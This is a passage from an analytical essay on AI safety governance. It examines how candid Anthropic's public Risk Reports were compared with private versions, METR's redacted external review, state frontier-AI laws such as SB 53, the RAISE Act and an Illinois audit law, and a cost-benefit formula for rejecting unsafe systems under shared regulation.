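The August report is still evidence against a simple version of Karnofsky's prediction. Anthropic no longer had to fear a compulsory pause, yet it gave the public the more reassuring part of what it believed. It may have wanted to avoid alarming customers, investors or governments, or to keep information from rivals, and removing the pause commitment did not remove those motives. Nobody can say whether a report under the old policy would have been worse. The private version was much franker, which suggests that the people assessing the risk felt fairly free to write what they thought, and that the company softened their assessment when it prepared the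 report for publication.

Five days after METR's findings appeared, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under version 3.4, the threshold can be met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic based its decision on expected progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

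This is better evidence for Karnofsky. Before 2026, Anthropic had used a similar doubling of progress to define its highest threshold for automated research, one of the thresholds he said the company was under pressure not to declare. Under the new policy, Anthropic declared it as a precaution, before it was sure that the doubling had happened. But the declaration came just after an outside evaluator had published much the same conclusion, and in a document where misleading investors can be illegal. Relying on expected progress also let Anthropic avoid conceding that its August report had been wrong. Softer consequences may have made the declaration easier, but outside scrutiny probably helped cause it.

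That scrutiny had limits. METR could freely give its highest-level conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of a lighter review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions. A reviewer whom the company can censor is still much better than none, because METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic could provide a stronger test of its candor by releasing the private versions of its Risk Reports after a year or two, when their secrets are worth less to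 rivals.

### Rules that bind every developer

A competitor clause has no purpose if the law holds every competitor to the same criterion. Anthropic recommends such rules. It wants third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough, with similar standards of evidence across countries.

American state laws fall well short of this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers,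 beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws largely leave the thresholds and safeguards to the companies. A developer that replaces a promise to pause with a list of goals can comply at least as easily as before, because it has fewer commitments to violate. Auditors could make it harder for a company to reinterpret its framework by checking whether it applied the same words the same way to two models. But if auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own framework, they can't do much about a framework that requires too little.

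Williams and Freund argue that if Anthropic really thinks the problem is collective, then by its own logic it should campaign harder for regulation. Its efforts so far have had a mixed reception. In October 2026, someone leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the bill was stronger in some respects, and weaker in others, than the existing proposal it was based on. He was not convinced that it was better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

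A shared criterion would also change how strict the test should be. In the first section's formula, rejecting a system is worthwhile if the probability that it is unsafe exceeds r + D/H, where r is the chance that a replacement does the same harm, D is the loss from delay and H is the harm from an unsafe system. Suppose r is 20 percent and D is 1 percent of H when one company acts alone. The company should then reject systems with more than a 21 percent chance of being unsafe. If a law binds every developer, r might fall to 2 percent, while D might rise fivefold because users can't turn to a rival in the meantime. The threshold would then fall to 7 percent, so it would be worthwhile under the law to reject some systems that a company acting alone should release. A larger share of rejections would be false, and false rejections would be harder to recognize because no rival would be selling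 a similar system that turned out to be harmless.
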